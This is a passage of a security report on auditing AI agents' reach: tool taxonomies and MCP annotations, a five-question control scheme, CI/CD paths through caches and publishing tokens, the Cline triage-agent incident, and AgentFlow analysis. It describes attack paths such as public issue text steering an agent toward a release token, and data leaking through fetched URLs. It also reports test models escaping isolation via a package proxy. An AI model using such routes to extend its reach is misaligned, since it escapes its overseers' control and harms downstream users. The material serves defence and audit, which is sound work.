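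To estimate use, Stein counted downloads of 3,854 of the servers from NPM and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. Action tools rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, and from 21 to 71 per cent among servers from registered companies. Tools for controlling browsers and whole computers accounted for much of the later growth. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of general-purpose server downloads involved action capabilities. Developers were increasingly installing tools that can make changes in environments with few built-in limits.

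The direction of this trend is more certain than its size. Only 36 per cent of the published tools are action tools, so the 65 per cent figure reflects which servers people install. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a browser package with 32 tools counts 32 times as much as installing a search server with one. Thirteen servers also account for 79 per cent of NPM downloads. A few popular browser packages could therefore explain a good part of the rise, and Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few such servers would affect the results.

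Coding agents also helped to write many of the servers that other agents use as tools. Stein looked for traces such as an agent named as co-author of a change, or a configuration file for a coding agent. Among newly published servers, the share with such traces from their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. The method misses code that a developer copied from a chat window, so the use of AI is probably higher, although it may also wrongly count a repository that only mentions an AI tool.

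Stein's data cover public tools but not those that companies build for themselves, which may well include the most consequential ones. Download counts can include servers that no agent ever called, and they miss servers that run remotely and those installed from private mirrors or cached copies.

Another weakness of the classification is that it relies on documentation, which can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools' descriptions with their source code across 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (about 10 per cent), and 35 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. For example, one tool described as only saving generated code to a file also changed the file's permissions. The study's checker is based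 on a language model, but in a test on 400 real tools with manually checked answers, 96 per cent of the mismatches it reported were genuine. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 of 10,831 servers.

### What these schemes leave out

The main omission in NIST's grid is how far an agent can reach. The coding agent that could reach twelve components belongs in the cell for writing in a trusted environment. Removing the registry token and separating the build cache took production out of its reach, but it stays in the same cell because it can still write to the same repository.

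The functional taxonomy doesn't capture the change either. It would class a push as running code if the agent uses a shell, and probably as a software extension if it uses a dedicated GitHub tool, though both start the same automation. Stein's categories have the same limitation, because a classification of tools doesn't cover what happens after the tool call. The registry token, the build cache and the release job are not tools, so they have no category. A taxonomy of tools doesn't need to include them, but an auditor who used one as a checklist for components would miss most of the path to production.

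The Model Context Protocol lets a server label its tools with annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the four that concern behaviour, which indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with an "open world" of external entities. If a label is missing, a harness should assume the riskier answer, though harnesses vary in how strictly they do so. The labels are hints that a server's developer can get wrong or falsify, and the protocol requires harnesses to distrust labels from any server they don't trust.

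Many tools also lack labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. Seventy-four per cent had at least one label, but one publisher supplied 45 per cent of the tools and labelled them all. Without that publisher, the figure was 53 per cent. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used a smaller sample and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. The label for destructive changes does not apply to read-only tools, and Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9 per cent of tools had it where it applied.

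Even complete and truthful labels would not show whose permissions a tool uses or what happens after the call returns. Stein also wants a finer scheme, because most tool use now falls into the action category, and suggests distinguishing actions by their duration, reversibility, consequences and degree of modification.

### Five questions about control

An auditor can ask five questions about any effect that an agent may cause through a component:

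1. Under whose identity does the effect occur?
2. Does it occur now or later?
3. Who decides on it?
4. Can it be undone?
5. Who can see it?

These questions combine ideas from the work on access control, the NIST approaches, and research on transactions. They are not an established standard. CAISI is trying to foster industry-led standards for agents through NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, so a common scheme may still emerge.

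**Identity** determines whose permissions apply. Each point where the identity changes, such as when a CI job acts on a change the agent made, is a likely place for a confused deputy and a good place to start looking for missing checks.

**Timing** determines whether the harness can still respond to an effect. An immediate effect happens while the task, the user and the record of earlier steps are still available. A delayed one may happen after the session has ended, when the person who approved the first step is no longer involved. An effect can also come too early. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent sends a job offer while approval for the hire is pending, and the approval is then denied. Sometimes a provisional step solves this, such as a reservation that expires unless someone confirms it.

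To answer **who decides**, the auditor has to name the person or program that could refuse the effect and the information they would base a refusal on. If no check set for the agent qualifies, there is a control gap. Of the five questions, only this one identifies gaps directly. The other four help the auditor rank the gaps and decide where to add a new check.

Undoing an effect usually means causing a second one that cancels the first. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A cancelling step can also do harm. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and a refund would be an error if it hadn't. An auditor should therefore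 record which operation reverses an effect, who can perform it and until when, rather than just labelling the effect "reversible".

**Visibility** matters because the operator has to see an effect to notice a mistake, which is the concern of NIST's monitoring approach, and because outsiders who see the effect may act on it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who responds to an offer that the agent later withdraws. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't undo what the supplier did in the meantime. They conclude that the only general protection is to control who sees an effect before it is final.

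The table gives typical answers for ten kinds of component. The answers may differ in a particular deployment, or between different effects of the same component.

| Component | Whose identity? | Now or later? | Who decides? | Can it be undone? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The user's, the agent's or the tool server's | Usually now | The harness, from the name and arguments of the call | Depends on the operation | The operator sees the call, but perhaps not what the server does with it |
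| Skills and plugins | Usually that of the agent or harness | Whenever the agent uses them, often in later tasks | Whoever installs them, and often nobody after that | Removal stops further use only | Anyone who reads the files, which few users do |
| Credentials | The identity behind the credential | Until it expires or someone revokes it | The service that accepts it | Revocation stops further use only | The service's operator, who may be unable to tell users of a shared credential apart |
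| Repositories | The agent's or a developer's | The change now, reactions to it later | Branch rules and reviewers | Yes for the change, not always for the reactions | Everyone with read access |
| Package registries | The publisher's when publishing, the installer's when the package runs | When someone installs the package | The registry for publishing, each installer for use | Withdrawal leaves installed copies in place | Everyone who can use the registry |
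| Build systems | The build job's | After a change or on a schedule | Whoever set up the trigger | A rebuild replaces the output, but a leaked secret stays leaked | People with access to the build logs |
| Deployment pipelines | The pipeline's | After the build, sometimes after approval | Release rules or a release manager | Often for software, less often for data | Operators, then the service's users |
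| Memory stores | The writer's at first, then that of whichever agent reads the entry | When an agent reads the entry | Often nobody | Deletion doesn't reverse actions based on the entry | Often only the agents that use the store |
| Other agents | The other agent's | When that agent acts | That agent's harness, under its own rules | Depends on the action | That agent's operator, perhaps in another organisation |
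| People | The person's own | When the person acts | The person, often relying on what the agent told them | Depends on the action | Whoever the person's action affects |

In the rows for build systems, pipelines, other agents and people, the identity changes and the effect may come after the agent's session has ended. The agent's log will not contain such effects, so an investigator has to find them in the records of other systems.

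Memory stores are easy to underestimate because saving a note changes nothing outside the agent. Suppose an agent misreads an old document and saves the note "releases of this project need no review". A month later, another run reads the note and skips the review. A harness that checked the second run's actions might still catch the skipped review, but nobody checked the note, and the second run could not tell that it came from a misreading.

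The table includes people because an agent can also cause effects by asking someone to act. A developer who changes a server setting at an agent's request uses permissions that the agent may lack. The developer also decides whether to make the change, but this is a check only if they understand the change well enough to refuse it. Someone who takes the message for a routine request may not consider refusing.

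A team can use the answers to decide which gaps to address first. These are usually the ones whose effects are permanent and visible to outsiders. A gap can wait if its effect stays on an internal test server and disappears with the next rebuild.

### A read-only tool that sends data out

A sales team uses an agent to prepare for meetings. The agent can read the company's customer records and has a tool that fetches web pages. The tool's server labels it read-only, and the harness approves read-only tools automatically. The agent reads in the records that a customer has an unannounced plan to close a factory. It then searches a trade news site for background, and the address it requests contains the customer's name and the words "factory closure".

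The news site has received the information, although nothing in the company's systems has changed. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the requested address, and that websites commonly log these addresses. The agent disclosed the information during an ordinary search for background, without anyone attacking it.

The label is accurate as the protocol defines it, because the tool doesn't modify its environment, but problems arise when people read more into it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the label means that a tool has no side effects and that a harness may approve such tools without asking the user. An example in IBM's annotation documentation describes a tool that queries external services "safely" and labels it both read-only and open-world. The same pairing appears in the most frequent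 set of labels in Trofimov and Novikov's census (read-only, non-destructive, harmless to repeat and open-world), which applied to 39.9 per cent of tools. Most of these tools came from the one dominant publisher, and without that publisher the share was 7.3 per cent.

The NIST schemes also make the tool look mild. It is a perception tool, and in the grid it falls under reading in an untrusted environment. The five questions give a different picture:

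- **Identity:** The request comes from the company's network or the tool server's. The site may not know who sent it, but the customer's name is in the address anyway.
- **Timing:** The disclosure happens as the request leaves, so inspecting the page that comes back is too late.
- **Decision:** The harness approved the call because of the tool's label and did not consider the content of the address, and a hostname filter would have missed it too. The disclosure is therefore a control gap.
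- **Undoing:** The company could ask the site to delete its logs, but not make anyone who had read them forget the name.
- **Visibility:** The site's operator can see the address. The company can see it only if the harness records the full arguments of each call.

How much the gap matters depends on what else the agent can do. The same tool would have little to disclose if the agent had no access to private data. Model Context Protocol makes this point with the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for three abilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A tool that fetches web pages provides the last two. An agent that can also read customer records has all three, even if all its tools are truthfully labelled read-only.

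A check can close this gap if it considers what the request contains. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm the request, or blocks it. Safe Url covers searches and page visits in OpenAI's Deep Research product, the kind of system that NIST's grid gives as its example of read-only access in an untrusted environment. The mechanism has to recognise the information to protect it, which is harder when the agent has paraphrased it. A search for "redundancy rules" in the factory's home town might reveal nearly as much as the customer's name.

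Checking the request doesn't help if the tool hides the transfer. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was described as converting a local PDF file into text but uploaded the file to an external service. The harness would receive only a local file path, which would not look suspicious. Someone has to read the tool's code or watch its network traffic to find the transfer. The operator can prevent it by running the tool in a sandbox without network access, where the upload fails regardless of the tool's label or description.

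## How do repositories, build systems and deployment pipelines extend an agent's reach?

A sandbox can block an upload, but it can't contain a coding agent's changes, because they are useful only once they leave the sandbox. After a change reaches the repository, other programs build, package and deploy it, and some of them run whatever code it contains.

### One line on its way to production

Suppose a coding agent working on a web shop needs a library that formats dates. It adds a single line with the library's name and version to the package manifest, the file that lists the outside packages the project depends on. In a typical setup, that line goes through seven steps before customers use the result.

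| Step | Which program acts? | Under whose identity? | Which credentials can it use? | Can a check tell that an agent wrote the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The harness, then the repository service | The agent's or a developer's | A token that can push to one branch, or to much more | Yes, if the agent has its own account |
| Automatic build | The CI job | The job's | A repository token and any secrets the team gave the job | The platform can before it starts the job, but the job's own steps rarely look |
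| Dependency installation | The package manager, inside the job | The job's | The same as the build | Usually not |
| Cache | The job that saves files, then every job that restores them | Each job's own | Those of each job in turn | Usually not |
| Artefact (the finished package or image) | The build tool, inside the release job | The release job's | Often a token for publishing | Usually not |
| Signature | A signing tool or service | The release job's | A signing key or a short-lived certificate | Only by looking up the commit |
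| Deployment | The deployment job | The pipeline's | Cloud credentials or a deploy key | Only by looking up the commit |

Teams arrange these steps differently. Many combine several in one job, which then holds the credentials for all of them.

The repository's history still shows who made the commit, so a later step could look up the author. The lookup identifies the agent only if the agent committed under its own account.

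### Deferred execution, stronger identity and shared state

When the agent adds the dependency line to a text file, nothing runs. The package manager downloads the library and executes its code later, on another machine, perhaps in a nightly release job. The harness checks the small text edit, but it has no tool call to refuse when the edit takes effect. To judge that effect at the time of writing, the harness would have to predict what every later program will do with the file.

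Many ordinary files can extend an agent's reach. The software company Elastic has published a detector for suspicious pipeline changes that covers workflow definitions, build instructions, package manifests and deployment scripts. It also covers editor settings, which can start a task when a developer opens a folder.

The job that runs the library's code also has more permissions than the agent. According to Elastic, a typical deployment workflow has access to cloud credentials, a package-publishing token, a container registry password and a repository token with write access. An agent that may only push to one branch has none of these credentials, but it chose code that runs in the job and can use them.

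Shared state is harder to spot. Two jobs share state when one can write something that the other later reads, such as a cache, a folder of finished packages or the disk of a build machine that keeps files between jobs. This is a problem when one job deserves less trust than the other. For example, a test job that runs unreviewed code can affect a release if it can write to a cache that the release job reads, even if the test job holds no secrets and its settings look harmless. Neither job's definition has to mention the other, so someone who reads both may still miss the connection. In the twelve-component example, the agent's path to production ran through a cache like this.

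### The commit and required review

Changes made by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are relatively easy to trace because its commits name Copilot as the author. GitHub also signs the commits and links each one to the log of the agent's session, so a reviewer can look up how a line was produced. Newly added packages are checked against a database of malware reports and serious vulnerabilities. This would catch a package with a known problem, but not one corrupted too recently to have been reported. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to watch especially for changes in the directory of workflow files. Those changes can alter what the pipeline does, as well as what it builds.

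An agent without its own account can also mislead automated checks. Elastic's detector, for example, uses the age of the author's account, the author's past contributions and whether the author belongs to the organisation. An agent that commits with a senior developer's token would look as trustworthy as that developer.

The usual safeguard at this step is required review, which blocks a merge until someone other than the author has approved it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of industry guidelines for protecting software against tampering, includes a strict version of this rule. At the highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. One can upload the change and the other review it, or both can review it.

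SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so on a strict reading an agent's change needs two human reviewers. Under GitHub's milder rule, one approval from someone other than the requester can be enough. If the agent works under a developer's account, the developer appears to be the uploader, so a single reviewer satisfies even SLSA's rule, though that reviewer may be the only human who has read the change.

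SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. One of its examples is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. A coding agent could arguably meet this wording, since its harness code may be strictly controlled. However, what the agent writes also depends on task descriptions, bug reports and web pages, and anyone who writes these may influence it. An organisation that grants the exemption because the harness is well protected overlooks most of what determines the agent's changes.

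Even two careful reviewers see only the date library's name and version unless they look up its code and the further packages it brings in. The review may also come too late to protect the build. Tests normally run on the agent's branch before the merge, so if an administrator has removed the approval step for workflows, the CI job may have executed the library before anyone looks at the pull request.

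### The build and its dependencies

The package manager installs the date library and all its dependencies. Some packages include a script that runs during installation, so outside code can run before the first test starts. That code has the job's access to files, networks and credentials.

Teams usually protect this step by pinning dependencies, which means specifying an exact version or, better, a cryptographic hash of the content. Some also refuse packages that are only a few hours or days old, to give others time to discover problems. According to the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a workflow that OpenAI used in signing its macOS apps downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a JavaScript library, and OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for three products. OpenAI traced the problem to the use of a reference whose content could change, instead of a pinned hash, and to the lack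 of a minimum age for new packages.

Pinning guarantees that every build gets the same content, but that content may still be unsafe. If the agent chose the version and wrote the hash itself, the pin only preserves the agent's choice. A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the problem before the period ends.

### The cache

The web shop's CI job caches the packages it downloads so that the release job can restore them instead of downloading them again. GitHub warns that a job restores cached files exactly as they are, and advises developers to treat them as untrusted input.

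Until June 2026, GitHub gave every workflow write access to the cache, including workflows that strangers could start. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job now gets read-only access to the cache of the default branch, the project's main line of development, if someone other than a collaborator on the repository can trigger it. Jobs that start after a push, on a schedule or by hand keep write access, as do jobs that use another branch's separate cache.

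This is an improvement, but it sorts jobs by the event that starts them, not by who wrote the text they process. For example, if an agent reads bug reports from the public and each new report starts it, its job should get read-only access to the cache. If the same agent runs on a nightly schedule instead, its job can still write to the cache, even though it reads the same reports. A push also counts as a trusted event, whether a person or an agent made it.

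Separate caches stop one job from changing the files that another job restores, but they don't affect files that both jobs would fetch anyway. In the web shop, a release job with its own cache would still download the date library specified in the manifest and get the same code.

### The publishing token

To publish a package, the release job must prove to the registry that it is authorized. Traditionally, someone creates a token and stores it in the job's settings, where it may remain valid for years. The newer method uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity. The CI platform issues a signed statement of which workflow is running in which repository. The registry accepts this statement in place of a stored token, but only for a short time, so a stolen copy soon stops working.

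A short-lived token limits how long a stolen credential works, but code inside a release job can still use the job's identity while it is valid, even if the team didn't mean to run that code. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. Outside code entered the legitimate release job through a shared cache and used the job's short-lived identity to publish 84 malicious package files across 42 packages (SLSA, 2026).

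Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure" because a test had found a problem, but the packages were already out by then. Standard provenance checks don't cover how a run ended, but SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Signature and provenance

A signature on an artefact shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed that exact content. Build provenance adds a signed record of how the artefact was built, which GitHub calls an attestation. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, this record includes the workflow, the repository, the commit and the event that triggered the build. An attestation has no security benefit unless someone verifies it.

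In-toto, an open framework for such records, can cover a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the files that went in and came out, with their hashes. A verifier compares these records with the plan and can check that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. If somebody swaps a file between the build and the release, the hashes no longer match. SLSA's recommended provenance format builds on in-toto's attestation format.

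SLSA grades build systems by how trustworthy their provenance is. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance record. This protects against an impostor who publishes a package under a project's name but can't produce a record from the project's repository. Build Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that one build can't influence another, for example through a cache, and the build's own code can't reach the signing key.

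The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. Several reports described these as SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because the build platform lacked the required isolation, and argues that a real Level 3 system would have blocked the route through the cache. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow, which moves trust from individual developers to whoever controls that workflow. A team that relies on a shared workflow should find out whether an agent can change it.

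Even a perfectly isolated build would include the date library, because the agent's line is part of the official source. The signed record of that build would be accurate, and in-toto's chain would be complete. Provenance shows where an artefact came from, not that its content is safe. GitHub warns that attestations do not guarantee security, and npm's *Generating provenance statements* notes that a package with provenance may still contain malicious code. Under SLSA, an artefact's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so the shop's own package could reach Level 3 while the date library has no provenance.

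### Deployment

The deployment job takes the signed artefact and installs it on the production servers, using cloud credentials or a deploy key. A common safeguard is to accept only artefacts from the expected repository and build system. SLSA recommends this to companies that want to be sure they deploy the same code that they tested and reviewed. It does not establish that the tests and reviews were good enough to find problems. In the TanStack case, the artefacts would have passed a check for the expected builder.

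Some projects also use rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. This is a strong defence against a compromised build platform. But a rebuilder who starts from the agent's manifest will install the same date library, so the results will match.

The line could therefore pass all of these safeguards, and the only human decision about it might be to approve a pull request. Whether this leaves a control gap depends on what the reviewer knew about the library. A reviewer who examined it could have refused it for good reason, but one who saw only its name had no information about what its code would do in production.

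### The Cline case

In February 2026, a similar chain of components contributed to an unauthorised software release involving Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. Developers can install the agent from npm as a command-line program. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted incoming issues (bug reports and requests). Any GitHub user could open an issue and so start the agent, which could run shell commands. The workflow's permissions looked modest: it could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code. However, it ran on the default branch and therefore shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had access to the tokens for publishing Cline's software. The chain of components was as follows:

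1. the text of an issue, which anyone could write
2. the triage agent
3. the shared cache
4. the nightly release job
5. the publishing token
6. the npm registry
7. the computers of developers who install Cline

All three mechanisms appear in this chain. The release job ran later than the agent, held stronger credentials and read a cache that the agent's job could write to. GitHub's later rule on read-only caches would probably have broken the chain at the third component, because anyone can open an issue.

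The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act on the report until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens. The team deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The exposed token wasn't visible on that page and stayed valid.

Eight days later, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a corrected version and revoked the token after about eight hours. In that time the package was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication.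 Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages. A researcher from the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

Nobody has publicly proved how the publishing token was compromised. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, attributes the release to a compromised token but Rizwan describes the path through the triage agent only as a possible attack, and names no culprit. The Hacker News presents that path as what happened, although it also reports that the person responsible and their aims are unknown. Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the path through the cache plausible but doesn't show that the person who published version 2.3.0 used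 it. The case is good evidence that a triage agent with modest permissions could reach a publishing token, but weaker evidence that somebody exploited the agent to get it.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through short-lived identities. A token that expired after the nightly release would have been useless on 17 February, no matter what the team had overlooked on the management page.

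### Is this ordinary software supply-chain security?

A security engineer could fairly object that none of this is specific to AI. SLSA's examples of threats include malicious commits to the programming language PHP, the compromised build platform at SolarWinds and the leaked upload credentials at Codecov. None of these attacks needed a coding agent, and neither did the TanStack attack. Rizwan concedes that the individual techniques in the Cline case were old and only their combination was new. The remedies are also familiar ones, such as separate caches, short-lived tokens and fewer credentials in each job.

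The objection is right about the remedies. But these controls depend on assumptions about who writes the input, and several of those assumptions fail when an agent writes it.

Ordinary supply-chain security limits who can change the code by limiting who has write access, but an agent with write access may act on text from people who have none. Rizwan considers giving a triage agent a shell "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". An operator can limit whose text reaches the agent. GitHub never shows Copilot any comments written by users without write access, and its automations, which run Copilot on a schedule or in response to events, by default ignore events triggered by such users. These filters apply to what people post on GitHub, so they don't cover other text the agent reads, such as a package's documentation when it is looking for a date library.

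Required review is meant to have a second person judge each change independently. By default, Copilot runs its code through its own review tool before it finishes a pull request. The tool may well find mistakes, but it would not count as a second trusted person under SLSA, and it could miss the same mistakes that Copilot missed when writing the code. If an organisation lets one agent approve another's changes, its records still show two names, but the changes have not had the human judgement that the review rule was meant to secure.

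Agents also create pressure to loosen approval requirements, and GitHub already lets administrators remove the approval step for workflow runs. Removing it has greater consequences when no person starts the task. GitHub notes that a pull request opened by one automation could trigger another, and it relies on human approval to stop workflows from running automatically in such a chain. If a repository has no approval step, the chain could continue without anyone deciding that it should.

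Much of supply-chain security concerns attackers and dishonest insiders, but an agent can cause the same effects without either. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test used a package registry proxy to get out of their isolated environment, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a package published by one of its models during a misconfigured evaluation had run on 15 outside systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Controls that only keep outsiders out of a pipeline would not be enough in such cases, because the agent already has permission to use the first component.

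## How can the components be found?

The permissions of Cline's triage workflow did not show the cache that connected it to the publishing tokens. No single record covers a whole path like this. Some of the evidence is in files, some in account settings and access lists, and some appears only while the programs run.

Asking an agent which components it uses is unreliable, though quicker than other methods. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) judge security test results from protocol records because an agent's report can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools it called. Auditors can use five other methods, each of which can miss different components.

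### Reading source code and configuration

The auditor starts with the harness's configuration and lists the tools, MCP servers, skills and plugins that it loads. The auditor then moves on to the workflow definitions, build scripts, package manifests and deployment scripts in every repository that the agent can write to. For each file, the auditor notes which programs it starts, what they read and write, and which credentials it refers to, then looks up the definition of anything new.

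External components are hard to find partly because programs record them in different places. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the separate files in which Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, VS Code and Cursor record their MCP servers. These files are in the user's profile, but many such programs also read a file inside each project. The paper's detector checks only the profile, so it misses servers that a project declares.

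Reading code can reveal components, including a job that runs once a year, before anyone runs the agent. It misses settings that exist only in a web console, names that a program assembles while running, and whatever happens inside another company's server.

A description of a system's components may show that a connection is possible without showing that anything passes through it. Hao and Tan examined six MCP servers, three of which they had deliberately built with weaknesses. Checks on detailed descriptions of the tools found all 12 weaknesses of the kinds the checks covered, with nine false alarms, while a plain list of components revealed none. Records of actual runs were still needed to show whether text from a protected email ended up in an outgoing message.

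### How AgentFlow maps an agent program

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, automate this reading for agents that developers write with a framework, a library of ready-made parts for agents. Ordinary program analysis follows one function as it calls another. In an agent program, a developer may simply put a tool in a list, and the framework later lets the model call it, so no line of the program contains the call. AgentFlow has rules for 143 constructs of this kind in five frameworks, and it translates them into a common graph with six types of node:

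- agents
- prompts
- models
- capabilities, which include tools, MCP servers and skills
- memory states
- control policies, such as approval rules and permission checks

AgentFlow connects these nodes in three graphs. The component graph shows which parts belong together, such as an agent and its model, and its links have no direction. The control-flow graph shows which capabilities an agent can start and which other agents it can hand over to. The data-flow graph shows how information can travel from a prompt to an agent, into a tool and back, between agents, and in and out of memory.

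In Wang and colleagues' example, a research agent has only a web search tool. It can hand over to an operations agent, which has a tool for sending email, and the two share a memory. The research agent's tool list does not include email, but the control-flow graph shows a path from it through the operations agent to the email tool. The data-flow graph shows that search results could follow the same path.

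The email tool requires approval for every call, and AgentFlow represents the approval rule as a node on the path. If agent *a* can start target *t* without approval, the graph contains the edge *a* → *t*. If approval rule *g* applies, the graph contains *a* → *g* → *t*. The target is still reachable, as it is behind a guarded edge in a reach graph, and an auditor can see which paths require approval.

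This representation loses some detail when agents share a rule. If one rule guards a support agent's email tool and a billing agent's payment tool, the graph also contains a path from the support agent to the payment tool, even though the program doesn't permit that access. The graph also omits approvals that the source code doesn't declare, such as a branch rule in GitHub's settings.

### How well AgentFlow works

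Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. Of these, 3,823 use LangChain or LangGraph, 947 CrewAI, 442 OpenAI's Agents SDK, 146 LlamaIndex and 41 Semantic Kernel. They compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools on a sample of 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support (counting LangChain and LangGraph as one).

| | AgentFlow | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar |
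|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed successfully | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Agents found | 738 | 284 | 149 |
| Capabilities found | 314 | 35 | 54 |
| Control policies found | 60 | None | None |
| Data-flow links found | 1,222 | None | None |
| Median nodes per project | 17 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Median links per project | 28 | 0 | 2 |

AgentFlow reports more, but these counts don't show how much of it is correct. Two of the researchers inspected its graphs for errors, but the paper gives no error rate.

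Wang and colleagues give error rates for one use of the graphs, a search of all 5,399 projects for paths on which a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. They found 4,357 such paths in 238 projects, or 4.4 per cent of those searched. (The abstract refers to 238 risks, but 238 is the number of projects.) The most common endpoint, in 129 projects, was a tool that sends data out. The published version of the search also accepts paths that have an approval rule, so a reported risk is not necessarily a control gap.

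Two researchers then read the source code behind 100 sampled reports and confirmed 73 of them. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow had misjudged the tool at the end of it, so 98 reports identified a real path. Thirteen of the misjudged tools accessed local files without changing them, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators. Most of these false alarms would still help someone who is listing components, because an agent can get information from a file or a database.

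The researchers also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no reported risk, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. This is a rate of nine missed risks per 100 such agents, not the share of all real risks that AgentFlow misses. If the projects contained 5,000 such agents, for example, the same rate would mean about 450 missed risks. The causes included tools that a program attaches while running and custom wrappers around commands.

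AgentFlow overestimates an agent's behaviour by design. Whether an agent calls a tool depends on the model's output at run time, so AgentFlow's graph includes every call and handover that the program permits. This makes the graph suitable for assessing reach.

AgentFlow's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents built on low-code platforms like Dify. A team that uses a finished coding agent has to examine its configuration another way. Even for a suitable program, the graph ends at the tool, so it would show that an agent can push to a repository but not that the push starts a CI job. To follow the path further, an auditor would need something like ARGUS, a research tool that analyses GitHub workflows.

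### Listing credentials and what each opens

In one method, the auditor lists every credential that can be used by the agent or by a program that acts on the agent's changes. These credentials may be in environment variables, configuration files, the CI platform's settings, secret stores and MCP servers. The auditor then looks up what each credential permits at the service that issued it, and which other programs hold a copy. If a credential opens a secret store, the auditor adds the credentials in that store to the list.

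This method reveals access that nobody has used yet. A token that a developer created for one repository may also give access to forty-nine others, which would not appear in the code or in a log of normal work.

Searching for credentials misses components that need no separate credential, such as a public website or a cache that the platform makes available to every job. The search also depends on complete records. Cline's management page showed no active tokens while an exposed token still worked, so an auditor should compare the issuer's list with the places where credentials are stored and account for any credential that appears in only one of them.

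### Working backwards from sensitive resources

An auditor can also begin with the resources where a harmful change would matter most, such as the production service, the customer database or the registry that holds the company's packages. The search then has four steps:

1. List every identity that can change the resource.
2. Find the programs and people that use each identity.
3. For each program, find out who can change its code, its settings and its inputs.
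4. Repeat the search for everything found, until no new names appear.

One way to find the components is to start from a resource and search the reach graph in reverse for everything that can reach it. If an agent turns up in the results, a path leads from it to the resource. This is useful when an organisation has many agents, because one search covers all of them. It can also uncover a path through a program that nobody associates with AI.

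The question about inputs is the easiest to forget, because a list of who can deploy doesn't include the cache that the release job reads.

A backward search can't find a path to a resource that is missing from the starting list. It also misses disclosures, such as the sales agent's web request, if the auditor asks only what can change a resource. For confidential data, the auditor has to ask what can read it and where those readers can send it.

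### Observing processes and network traffic

To observe the system, the auditor records which processes start, which files they open and which addresses they contact while the agent and pipeline do normal work. The auditor then matches each program and address to a component on the list and investigates any without a match.

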